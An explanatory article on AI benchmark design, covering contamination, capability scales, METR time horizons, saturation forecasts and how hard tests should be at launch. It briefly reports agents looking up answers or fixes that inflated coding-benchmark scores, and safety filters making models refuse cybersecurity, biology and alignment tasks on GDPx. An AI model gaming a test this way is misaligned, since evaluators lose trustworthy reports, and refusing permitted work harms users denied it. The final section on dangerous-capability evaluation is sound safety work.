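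Burnham also disputes that the effects have been small, given how much investors and customers now spend on AI. When he cited an older language test as an early sign of this, Adamczewski objected that little would have changed if AI had stopped improving at the level needed to pass it. Burnham thought models at GPT-4's level would still have had a large economic effect over time. Nobody can settle that argument from today's economy, because newer models arrived before companies had worked out how to use the earlier ones.

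Neither of them thinks the scores are fake, but they disagree about how far a result generalizes beyond the test. Adamczewski's best point is that nobody can say exactly which tasks count as similar. The MaxxBench results give a rough figure for very similar tasks, on which both models kept a little over 80% of their original scores. The gap is far wider for work that is less like an exam. Leading models have saturated GPQA, but two of them produced acceptable work on only about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

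### Telling the two explanations apart

Greater ability explains most of the rise on FrontierMath. The problems were unpublished, the developer that led in June had no special access, and errors in the test had been hiding progress. Contamination explains ERNIE's perfect score on HumanEval much better than greater ability does, because the questions had been public for years.

Coding benchmarks fall in between. The largest effect of blocking leaks that Dan and colleagues cite comes from another team's repair of SWE-Bench Pro, after which one model lost 186 passes and gained 15, a net loss of 23 percentage points on 731 tasks. Even if the record score of 80.3% was inflated by that much, the best score still rose from 23% to 57% in eight months, a gain of about 34 points. Designers would make the next test far too easy if they attributed the whole 57-point rise to leaks, and would expect too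 much of the next models if they attributed it all to ability, especially near the top of the scale, where most of the recent gains on SWE-bench Multilingual came from looking up answers.

These estimates would be more reliable if evaluators more often ran both old and new models on both old and fresh questions. If a new model gains as much on the fresh questions as on the old ones, it has probably become more able. If it gains mainly on the old ones, contamination or training aimed at the test is more likely. The two sets don't need to be exactly as hard as each other, as long as evaluators compare gains in log-odds and scores on both sets are well away from the floor and ceiling. A single drop on new questions, like Haiku's on DeepSWE, isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

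Burnham suggests broadening this check by keeping hidden benchmarks for very different activities, such as routine office work and video games, and seeing whether scores on them rise together. He admits that even this could mislead, because an AI company might happen to buy training tasks that closely resemble one of the hidden tests.

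## Can a benchmark's saturation be predicted from past trends?

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so extending a trend in AI ability requires a scale with no upper limit. Researchers have built one scale that compares models by their scores on many benchmarks and another that measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. On both scales, the best models have improved fairly steadily for years, so researchers can estimate when a benchmark will saturate. These estimates work reasonably well about a year ahead if models already score well above zero. For a new benchmark on which models score near zero, the predicted date can be far too late.

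### Linking benchmarks through the models they share

Ho and colleagues use the equation score = σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope. A single score isn't enough to determine these three unknowns, but scores from many models on overlapping sets of benchmarks are, because each model has the same C on every benchmark it takes.

Two benchmarks with a slope of 1 can place three hypothetical models, P, Q and R, on the same capability scale, even if P and R never took the same test. P scores 50% on the easier benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Q scores 88% on it, which is 2 in log-odds, so Q is two units more capable than P. On the harder benchmark, Q scores 12%, or −2 in log-odds, so that benchmark's difficulty is two units above Q's capability. R scores 50% on the harder benchmark, so its capability equals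 that difficulty, which is four units above P's capability.

A further benchmark's slope can be estimated from models whose capability gap is already known. If models P and Q take a third test and their log-odds of a correct answer differ by 6, instead of the 2 expected at a slope of 1, the test's slope is 3, and improving models move from low to high scores on it faster.

No set of values fits real scores exactly, so a computer looks for the values that minimize the squared errors. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, the old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They found a steady rise of 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which the fit did not assume because it doesn't use release dates.

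Multiplying that rise by a benchmark's slope gives a forecast of how fast the log-odds of the best score will increase. At a slope of 5.5, they increase by about three units a year, the pace assumed for the invented 500-question test. The best score then goes from 5% to 90% in about 20 months. At a slope of 1, the same increase takes more than nine years.

The slope of a new benchmark is unknown and hard to estimate from scores near zero. Suppose the best model scores 2%, or −3.9 in log-odds. If the slope is 5, the benchmark's difficulty is 0.8 units above the model's capability, and the best models will reach 50% in about 17 months. If the slope is 2, the gap is 1.9 units and they will need three and a half years. Ho and colleagues think they somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because nearly all the available scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. If so,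 a forecast based on those estimates would put saturation too late.

### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Its staff pay skilled professionals to attempt each task and take the geometric mean of the successful times. A model then tries every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

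log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(task length)

The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

The slope b averages about 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), so each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 80% of 24-minute tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's published horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which is close to this pattern.

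METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January. The new tasks changed the recent trend:

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements again. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 110 days.

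The capability and time-horizon scales largely agree. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with known horizons to fit a formula that converts capability into time horizon, and tested it on the rest. The formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while the median single benchmark explained 62%. Under the formula, each gain of 0.55 units in capability multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so if capability rises at a steady rate, the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

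### From steady doubling to an S-curve

If a model solves every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, its score is the share of tasks shorter than the horizon. If most tasks are of medium length, a steadily doubling horizon passes few of them at first, then many, then few again, so the score follows an S-curve.

Real models fail some short tasks and solve some long ones, which smooths the curve. The table uses METR's slope of 0.6 and a horizon that doubles every four months. The first benchmark contains only four-hour tasks. The second has equal numbers of tasks lasting 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours, 16 hours and 64 hours.

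| Month | Time horizon | Score, all tasks 4 hours | Score, mixed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 minutes | 3% | 7% |
| 8 | 15 minutes | 8% | 17% |
| 16 | 1 hour | 23% | 32% |
| 24 | 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 | 16 hours | 77% | 68% |
| 40 | 64 hours | 92% | 83% |
| 48 | 256 hours | 97% | 93% |

The horizon quadruples from each row to the next. The score on the uniform benchmark rises 27 points in each of the middle steps but only about 5 in the first and last. Mixing task lengths makes the curve less steep, as mixing difficulties did on the invented test.

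When METR has only a model's average score on a benchmark, it runs this calculation in reverse. It assumes a slope of 0.6 and finds the horizon that would produce that score. METR warns of large errors when the horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length.

The same assumption gives a simple way to forecast benchmark scores. If a benchmark's tasks are of similar length, each doubling of the horizon adds 0.6 to the log-odds of the score, whatever that length is. Two benchmarks with known histories show how well this would have worked with METR's doubling times of 131 and 89 days. METR fitted them partly to data from the same period, so this checks the conversion from horizon to score and isn't a true forecast.

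On SWE-bench Verified, the launch score in August 2024 was 33%. The rule predicts a best score between 82% and 93% for the end of 2025. If the noise ceiling was about 84%, as OpenAI's review of faulty tasks implied, the prediction falls to between 72% and 79%. The actual best score was 80.9%.

Scores on FrontierMath's first three tiers started at 2% in November 2024, and the rule predicts between 22% and 50% for June 2026. Correcting the launch score for the 42% of problems found to be faulty raises the prediction to between 34% and 64%. Claude Fable 5 scored 87%. Models reached that score in 19 months, while the rule predicted it would take 26 to 38.

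The difference is not very surprising, since METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, with some machine learning and cybersecurity. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it has found similar exponential trends in other fields but expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. FrontierMath may have had a steeper slope than 0.6, or models may have improved faster in mathematics than in software, and two scores aren't enough to tell which.

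### How good is the ruler?

The longest tasks matter most for measuring the newest models, and METR has few of them. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that would take a person eight hours or more, five had measured human times and the rest had only estimates. When METR added a preview of Claude Mythos in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues have since added much longer tasks.

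Changing the tasks also changes the results for old models. In the January revision, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one GPT-4 version's horizon fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Older models mostly moved down and newer ones up, so the trend became steeper even though the models hadn't changed. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* compares the seven models measured on both versions and finds that a tenfold difference in horizon on the old version corresponds to about a sixteenfold difference on the new one, though with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from about 10 to 25.

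The pace of improvement is more certain than the time horizon of any single model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. The analysis couldn't rule out an error that grows with task length, which might happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people.

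The trend is also clearer over several years than over a few months. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the confidence intervals of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the latter came out 15 months later and was obviously better. This chart is therefore little help to a designer who wants to tell whether progress sped up last quarter.

The time a task takes a person is only a partial guide to how hard it is for AI. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Its curve relating difficulty to task length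 is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted held-out results better than the standard method did.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result matters to anyone who builds a benchmark by spreading tasks over a range of human completion times. Despite their apparent spread, tasks that take people 2, 10 and 30 minutes would be about equally hard for models, which would probably learn to solve them at about the same time.

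Past trends may also be a poor guide to progress on very long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) observes that people can usually divide a month of software work into smaller pieces, but not an hour spent on one bug. If AI agents can do the same, a model that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of almost any size. Horizons could then jump instead of doubling at the old rate. She expects this to work only partly, because dividing up a six-month project well may itself take months.

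There are few independent checks on these trends. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* audits 62 AI systems up to August 2026, and 73% of its main measurements come from METR's programme. Those measurements share tasks and methods, so they may share errors. It is also hard to forecast from training compute instead of dates, because only seven of the 62 systems have both a public compute estimate and a time horizon. Developers of closed models rarely disclose compute, and none of the open-weight models in the sample has a METR measurement.

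### Exponential growth or a slowing curve?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the METR data also fit a slowing curve. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. The curve's turning point was 6 June 2025, so on this fit growth had already begun to slow.

The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve, but the comparison is biased towards the S-curve. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes and fitted their curve to minimise those errors, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. Errors in minutes depend mostly on the newest models, which have the longest horizons. A curve could put the original GPT-4 at four times its horizon of about five minutes and be wrong by only 16 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge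 that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them. METR objects to S-curves because their early part looks exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the predicted ceiling.

Results from later models rule out a simple S-curve with a turning point around June 2025. Such a curve reaches half its final height at the turning point. Models released around then had horizons between about 94 and 138 minutes, which implies a ceiling of roughly three to five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper appeared, and GPT-6 Astra reached about a work week that autumn. Revisions to the task set are far too small to explain the difference.

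The paper's second model, which is harder to dismiss, treats ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. When one component levels off, a newer one can keep the product growing, so overall growth looks exponential until the last component slows. The fitted model put the turning point for reasoning in June 2026, and its projection stayed close to METR's until about July 2026, then flattened.

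That flattening hadn't appeared by November. But Ge and colleagues had predicted it only if there was no further breakthrough as important as reasoning, and adding a third component to their model can explain the continued growth. Progress may depend on a series of breakthroughs, but the model doesn't predict when the next one will come, so a benchmark designer can't use it to predict when scores will stop rising.

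The two projections were similar for about eight months after the last data point. Many benchmarks take about that long to build, so the dispute mattered less to most designers than it seems.

### When the pace changes

An exponential trend can also underestimate progress. When Ho and colleagues let the rate of improvement change once, the best fit had capability rising by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Their figure of 0.55 is an average over the two periods.

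They also tested how soon their method could detect such a change. In moderately noisy simulated data, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But it also flagged an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so a flag is little more than a reason to investigate.

The pace of improvement may have changed again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff had eleven weeks of access to internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), growth on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.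 Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

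For a benchmark with a slope of 5.5, the different rates give these times for the best score to rise from 5% to 90%:

| Pace | Units a year | Months from 5% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 0.35 | 32 |
| Average up to late 2025 | 0.55 | 20 |
| After April 2024 | 0.69 | 16 |
| 1.4 times that (all developers) | 0.97 | 12 |
| 1.9 times that (Anthropic) | 1.31 | 9 |

The last two rows apply METR's ratios to a slightly different index, so they are only illustrations.

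Public measurements show a smaller change. Epoch AI's index rose by 12 points between January and September 2026, a rate of about 18 points a year, compared with an earlier rate of 15.5. The doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) reported in November is, if anything, longer than the 89 days METR found in January for the period since 2024, though the tasks differ. The smaller speed-up of 1.4 therefore seems a better guide than the headline figure to how much faster models will improve on benchmarks.

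The pace of AI progress could still increase. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop this acceleration from growing. If better models speed up the research that produces their successors, forecasts that assume a constant doubling time will again underestimate progress.

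People who expected a sharp acceleration have also been wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) says he had seen fairly good arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August of that year. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. He put the doubling time in 2025 at about 135 days, faster than the historical 210 days but not dramatically so.

### How far ahead the forecasts have worked

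Ho and colleagues tested their method by extending the capability trend as of the start of September 2024. Their forecast for the next year was slightly too low. This is encouraging because they deliberately chose a difficult date, just before reasoning models appeared. But a small error in forecasting capability can still cause a large error in forecasting a benchmark score. With a slope of 5.5, a capability forecast that is 0.2 units too low gives a predicted score of 50% when the actual score will be 75%.

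The time horizon allows a test over a longer period. The table projects the horizons of two earlier models forward to September 2026, using several published doubling times. GPT-6 Astra came out that month with a horizon of about 40 hours, or one work week.

| Starting model | Doubling time | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (1 hour) | 7 months, the trend since 2019 | 6 hours |
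| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (1 hour) | 4 months, a possible faster trend from 2024 | 25 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (5.3 hours) | 196 days, since 2019 | 15 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (5.3 hours) | 131 days, since 2023 | 25 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (5.3 hours) | 89 days, since 2024 | 51 hours |

Over 19 months, the forecast from the long-run trend was too low by a factor of more than six. The forecast from the faster trend, which METR mentioned only as a possibility at the time, was much more accurate. The three forecasts projecting nearly ten months ahead from Opus 4.5 ranged from 15 to 51 hours, and the one based on the most recent data came closest. The comparison is rough because Astra's figure comes from a newer set of tasks.

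That range is narrow enough for a designer to plan around when it is converted into benchmark scores. At METR's slope of 0.6, the difference between 15 and 51 hours is about 1.1 in log-odds, which is the difference between forecasts of 37% and 63% on a benchmark in the middle of its range. Forecasts three years ahead are harder to plan around. Ho and colleagues forecast a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks, and that interval doesn't allow for a change in the pace of progress.

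The starting score matters as much as the distance. The simple rule was badly wrong about June 2026 when it started from FrontierMath's launch score of 2%. Starting from GPT-5's 29% in August 2025, it gives between 62% and 76% for ten months later, or between 80% and 89% with the noise ceiling taken into account. The actual score was 87%. The horizon trend was a decent guide to FrontierMath once models had started solving a fair share of its problems, but nobody knew about the ceiling until May 2026. Designers have to make their forecast earlier, before any model is strong enough to expose errors in the answer key.

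## How hard should a new benchmark be at launch?

Designers can work backwards from how long they want a benchmark to last. If the log-odds of the best score rise at a steady rate, and a score of 90% marks the end of the test's use, then

useful life in years = (logit 0.9 − logit launch score) / yearly gain in log-odds

A test on which the best models score 5% at launch lasts until they score 90%, a gain of 5.14 logits, or log-odds units (from −2.94 to 2.20). At three logits a year, that takes 1.7 years.

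| Launch score | Log-odds | Life at 3 units a year | Life at 6 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.39 | 1.2 years | 0.6 years |
| 10% | −2.20 | 1.5 years | 0.7 years |
| 5% | −2.94 | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |
| 1% | −4.60 | 2.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 0.1% | −6.91 | 3.0 years | 1.5 years |

These numbers are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that models improve at a constant pace, that a perfect model would score 100%, and that the launch score is the best that current models can do. They also use 90% as the point where every test stops being useful, although the real point depends on which models people want to compare.

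The assumption that a perfect score is possible matters least. If noise caps scores at 85%, a test on which models score 1% at launch is finished less than three weeks sooner at the slower pace, although it then counts as finished at a score of 76.5%.

A wrong guess about how fast models will improve does more damage. If models improve by six units a year, a test on which they score 0.1% at launch lasts 1.5 years. That is less time than a test with a launch score of 5% lasts if they improve by three units a year.

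The extra time a benchmark gains from a very low launch score is also less useful. At three units a year, the best models take 1.3 years to climb from 0.1% to 5%, and for most of that time they would get only a few questions right on a 500-question test. The climb from 5% to 90% takes 1.7 years wherever the test started. Making a test harder therefore delays the period in which it separates models well, but doesn't lengthen that period.

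### Which rate to assume

One-year gains on real benchmarks show how fast scores rise more directly than trends in general capability do. The 2025 figures below are calculated from scores in Epoch AI's analysis of the AI Digest survey, and those for SWE-Bench Pro from OpenAI's audit. The last column applies each rate of gain to a hypothetical test with a score of 2% at launch.

| Benchmark | Rise in best score | Gain in log-odds per year | Life of a test launched at 2% |
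|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 55% to 80.9% | 1.2 | 4.9 years |
| OSWorld, 2025 | 24.5% to 72.6% | 2.1 | 2.9 years |
| Cybench, 2025 | 35% to 82% | 2.1 | 2.9 years |
| Remote Labor Index, Oct 2025 to Nov 2026 | 2.5% to 41.3% | 3.3 | 1.8 years |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 2% to 40.7% | 3.5 | 1.7 years |
| SWE-Bench Pro, eight months | 23.3% to 80.3% | 3.9 | 1.6 years |

The table treats periods of twelve or thirteen months as a year, and scales up SWE-Bench Pro's gain of 2.6 units in eight months.

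The two benchmarks that started near zero gained more than three units, while OSWorld, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, which started higher, gained about two or fewer. SWE-Bench Pro appears to be an exception, but its gain may be inflated because agents were looking up fixes. If that added 23 points to the final score, the most that earlier evidence suggested, the gain drops to about 2.2 units a year. Six benchmarks are too few to establish a rule, but a designer who plans to launch near zero would do better to assume a gain of three or four units a year than the one or two typical of tests already in mid-range.

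Other cases fall well outside the table's range. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8.5% to 54.8% in about 20 months, or roughly 1.5 units a year. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software rose from under 1% to 62.7% in half a year, or more than ten units a year.

The gains also depend on the starting date. Measured from the scores that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024, the gains in 2025 shrink to 0.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.8 on FrontierMath, because much of the year's progress had arrived in that one announcement. A single model also produced a large gain on GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over long texts. Earlier scores were below 40%, and Claude Mythos scored 80%, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. That is a gain of at least 1.8 units, or seven months of progress at three units a year.

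*AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem*, an informal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the more basic objection that most benchmark scores have no natural unit, so the slope on a chart partly reflects which tasks the designer chose. Using log-odds doesn't solve this, because the slope still depends on the tasks. The formula is safest when the designer takes the rate from a benchmark with similar tasks and a similar starting score.

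### Press's advice and the "−200%" test

The best-known advice on launch scores comes from Ofir Press, one of the makers of SWE-bench. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* summarises his view that a benchmark is already dead if the top model scores 80% at launch, and that a good one should start between 0.1% and 10%. The formula broadly supports this. At three units a year, a benchmark launched at 80% lasts about three months, while one launched in Press's range lasts 1.5 to 3 years. At six units a year, the same range gives only nine to 18 months.

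Press also tells designers to imagine tests on which systems would score −200%. By this he means finding questions so hard that "even if the models improve 3x they'll still get zero" (quoted in Chen, *State of Benchmarks*).

This makes sense as an attitude because it pushes designers to think about models that don't exist yet, but it has two problems as a measurement. Tripling a very small score adds only about 1.1 units of log-odds, which is less than five months of progress at three units a year. Models also score zero today both on tasks they will solve next year and on tasks they will solve in ten years.

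*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* advises treating a 0% score over many attempts as a sign that the task or grader may be broken, before concluding that the model is incapable. One common fault it lists is a reference solution that fails the test's own grader.

A score of zero is also less informative on a small test. A model that fails all 50 tasks on a test could still have a true success rate of nearly 6%, which would leave only about 1.7 years of use at three units a year. If a model fails all 1,000 tasks on a larger test, its true rate is probably below 0.3%, which would leave at least 2.7 years. Wei recommends at least 1,000 examples to reduce chance variation. Even 1,000 tasks can't reliably distinguish a true rate of 0.1%, the bottom of Press's range, from zero, because a model with that rate would fail every task more than a third of the time.

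ProgramBench asks models to rebuild programs such as SQLite from scratch without internet access. Every leading model scored 0% at launch, but GPT-5.5 solved a first task a week later, according to Snorkel AI (2026). One task is a low score, but it gave the designers their first evidence of how capable a model must be to score above zero.

A benchmark can fall within Press's range overall and still be too hard in places. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes a benchmark covering eleven valuable fields, from chip design to law, on which the best model scored 12% in November 2026. On the finance and legal tasks, practically every model scored exactly zero. The benchmark can therefore rank models in several fields, but not yet in finance or law.

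Safety filters also lower some scores on GDPx, regardless of how difficult the tasks are. Kan and colleagues explain that these filters sometimes stop a model from working on cybersecurity, biology or alignment tasks, which pulled down the overall scores of models including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If a developer relaxes a filter, the score can rise immediately. To estimate how long a benchmark will stay useful, a designer needs a launch score that excludes those refusals.

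### Difficulty in human hours

Designers can use task length to set difficulty when every model scores zero. Suppose a benchmark takes six months to prepare and the designer wants two years of use after that. The tasks then have to suit models 30 months from now. If time horizons double every seven months, tasks should be 2^(30/7), or roughly 20, times as long as the current horizon. If horizons double every four months, the factor is 2^(30/4), or about 180.

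By this rule, the best model solves half of the tasks at the end of the two years, so the test isn't yet saturated. With the typical slope of METR's curves, going from 50% to 90% takes another 3.7 doublings, which is 15 months at the faster pace and 26 at the slower one. Designers shouldn't count on that much extra time, because the same slope implies a gain of only 1.0 to 1.8 units of log-odds a year, and most of the benchmarks in the table above rose faster.

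GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 working hours in September 2026. A task 20 times as long would take a skilled person about 20 weeks, and one 180 times as long would take about three and a half years. Few organisations could pay skilled people to complete even one three-year task to find out how long it takes, and models may be able to split such a project into shorter pieces. Designers who believe the faster rate can therefore hardly rely on task length alone to keep a benchmark difficult for two years.

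The estimated doubling time can also change while the designer is still working on the benchmark. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. For the same 30 months, a designer would need tasks about 13 times longer than the current horizon under the November estimate and about 83 times longer under the February estimate. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin.

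### Leaving a margin

Designers can allow for an uncertain rate of improvement by planning for a faster one than they expect. The table compares two plans, both for six months of preparation and two years of use. A designer who plans for three units a year picks tasks on which today's best model scores about 0.5%, while planning for 4.5 units a year lowers that score to about 0.01%. The columns give the best model's score at launch and the number of months after launch until the best score reaches 5% and 90%.

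| Actual gain per year | Planned for 3: launch score | 5% after | 90% after | Planned for 4.5: launch score | 5% after | 90% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3% | 8 months | 39 months | 0.03% | 31 months | 62 months |
| 3 | 2.2% | 3 months | 24 months | 0.05% | 18 months | 39 months |
| 4.5 | 4.5% | at launch | 14 months | 0.1% | 10 months | 24 months |
| 6 | 9.1% | before launch | 9 months | 0.2% | 6 months | 17 months |

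The margin helps if progress is fast, because the harder test lasts 17 months instead of nine. But if progress stays at three units a year, the harder test gives almost no information for its first year and a half. A designer also cannot directly check that today's best model would solve about one task in 8,500.

A spread of difficulties is a cheaper form of insurance. Suppose one test has tasks that are all equally hard, and another has three equal groups of tasks on which the best model scores 20%, 2% and 0.1%. Both start at about 7%. If models gain three units a year on every task, the scores develop as follows:

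| Years after launch | Equally hard tasks | Three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 7% |
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 97% | 72% |
| 3 | over 99% | 96% |

Scores reach 90% after about 1.6 years on the test with equally hard tasks, and after 2.6 years on the mixed one. The mixed test can also compare models from the first day, because it includes some tasks they can already do. Like any wide-ranging test, though, it is less precise.

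SWE-bench Verified had this kind of spread. By Chen's count, people could solve 194 of its 500 tasks in under 15 minutes. Scores started at 33%, far above Press's range, and at three units a year the formula would have predicted that the benchmark would last less than a year. Scores reached 93.9% after about 20 months, as Press noted on Hacker News in April 2026. Memorised fixes probably raised scores at the end, so the benchmark might have lasted even longer without contamination.

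But the groups have to differ in difficulty for models, and designers often know only how hard each group is for people. On FrontierMath, Claude Fable 5 scored about the same on the hardest tier as on the other three.

### Goel's objection

Goel argues that benchmark designers should minimise the score a model reaches after someone has tried hard to raise it, rather than the score at launch.

He suggests imagining that a developer trained a model on many tasks like the benchmark's until it scored 90%, then asking what that model would still be unable to do. If it would still lack most of the ability the benchmark is named for, a low score at launch will soon give way to a high score that is weak evidence of that ability.

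His proposal fits into the formula. Suppose a model scores 1% in its standard setup, and a week of work on prompts and software raises that to 8%. If models improve by three units a year, the benchmark's useful life is 2.3 years calculated from the 1% score and 1.5 years from the 8% score. On ARC-AGI-3, the two settings that OpenAI changed raised the score by 1.4 units, which shortened the benchmark's apparent life by nearly six months without any change in the model.

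Some designers reply that they want to know how a model performs without special prompts. Goel answers that a developer can train the effect of a good prompt into the next model, so any difficulty that comes from leaving such prompts out is temporary. This is a persuasive point about how long a benchmark will last, but a weaker objection to publishing the score without special prompts, which shows the performance ordinary users will get today. A designer can report scores with and without them and use the higher one to estimate the benchmark's lifetime.

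Goel's disagreement with Press is narrower than it sounds. Goel acknowledges that Press's guide also warns about shortcuts, though only in a bonus section that Goel thinks readers skip. He also expects removing shortcuts to delay saturation. Their advice conflicts when a designer must choose between tasks that models fail for an unknown reason and tasks on which models do slightly better but fail for a reason the designer understands. Press's range would allow either, while Goel's argument supports choosing the second, even if the launch score is higher.

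### The price of each mistake

For a benchmark that ranks models, starting too easy is usually a worse mistake than starting too hard. If models improve by three units a year, a test with a starting score of 50% lasts about nine months, and its designers can't recover the part of the scale that models have already passed. A test that starts too hard ranks models poorly at first, but it will do so better later if its tasks are sound and models keep improving.

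Waiting for models to catch up with a benchmark also has drawbacks. Until a model solves some tasks, nobody can tell whether the remaining failures are due to the model's limits or to flawed tasks, and the designers may have spent a lot of money. A host on Epoch AI's podcast said some recent benchmarks cost millions of dollars. Tom Adamczewski replied that the value of benchmarks is rising too, because if every other test were saturated, the one team with a working benchmark would have something very valuable.

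Designers can use this imbalance to decide how much extra difficulty to add. If the harm from each kind of mistake grows in proportion to its size, a standard result from inventory theory applies. Suppose making a benchmark one unit too easy is four times as bad as making it one unit too hard. Designers should then plan for the pace of improvement that they think models have a one-in-five chance of exceeding. If they see a one-in-five chance that models will gain more than 4.5 units a year, they should plan for 4.5. If both mistakes are equally bad, they should plan for the pace they think is equally likely to be too high or too low.

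Developers can keep running a saturated test to check that a new version of a model hasn't lost an old ability. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* describes it as normal for a test to start with tasks that fewer than 10% of attempts solve and later become a check that nearly all attempts must pass. This is useful to a company with its own models, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between two models that both score 97%.

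### Tests for dangerous abilities

Safety tests need a different rule, because their difficulty has to match the danger. Evaluators typically reason that if a model can't do a certain task, it can't do a more harmful thing that requires the same skill. Once models pass the test, evaluators can no longer use that argument to rule out the dangerous ability, but they haven't shown that it exists either. If the test is harder than the harmful act itself, a model can fail it and still be dangerous, so the result can wrongly reassure people.

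A safety test therefore should not aim for the lowest possible launch score, because that pushes designers toward false reassurance. It is better to start from the harmful act and make the test somewhat easier, so that it gives early warning. Under AISI's two estimates of the doubling time, an evaluator who wants six months' warning needs tasks 1.7 or 2.4 times shorter than the dangerous one. Looking ahead 30 months instead gives factors of 13 and 83, which are much further apart.

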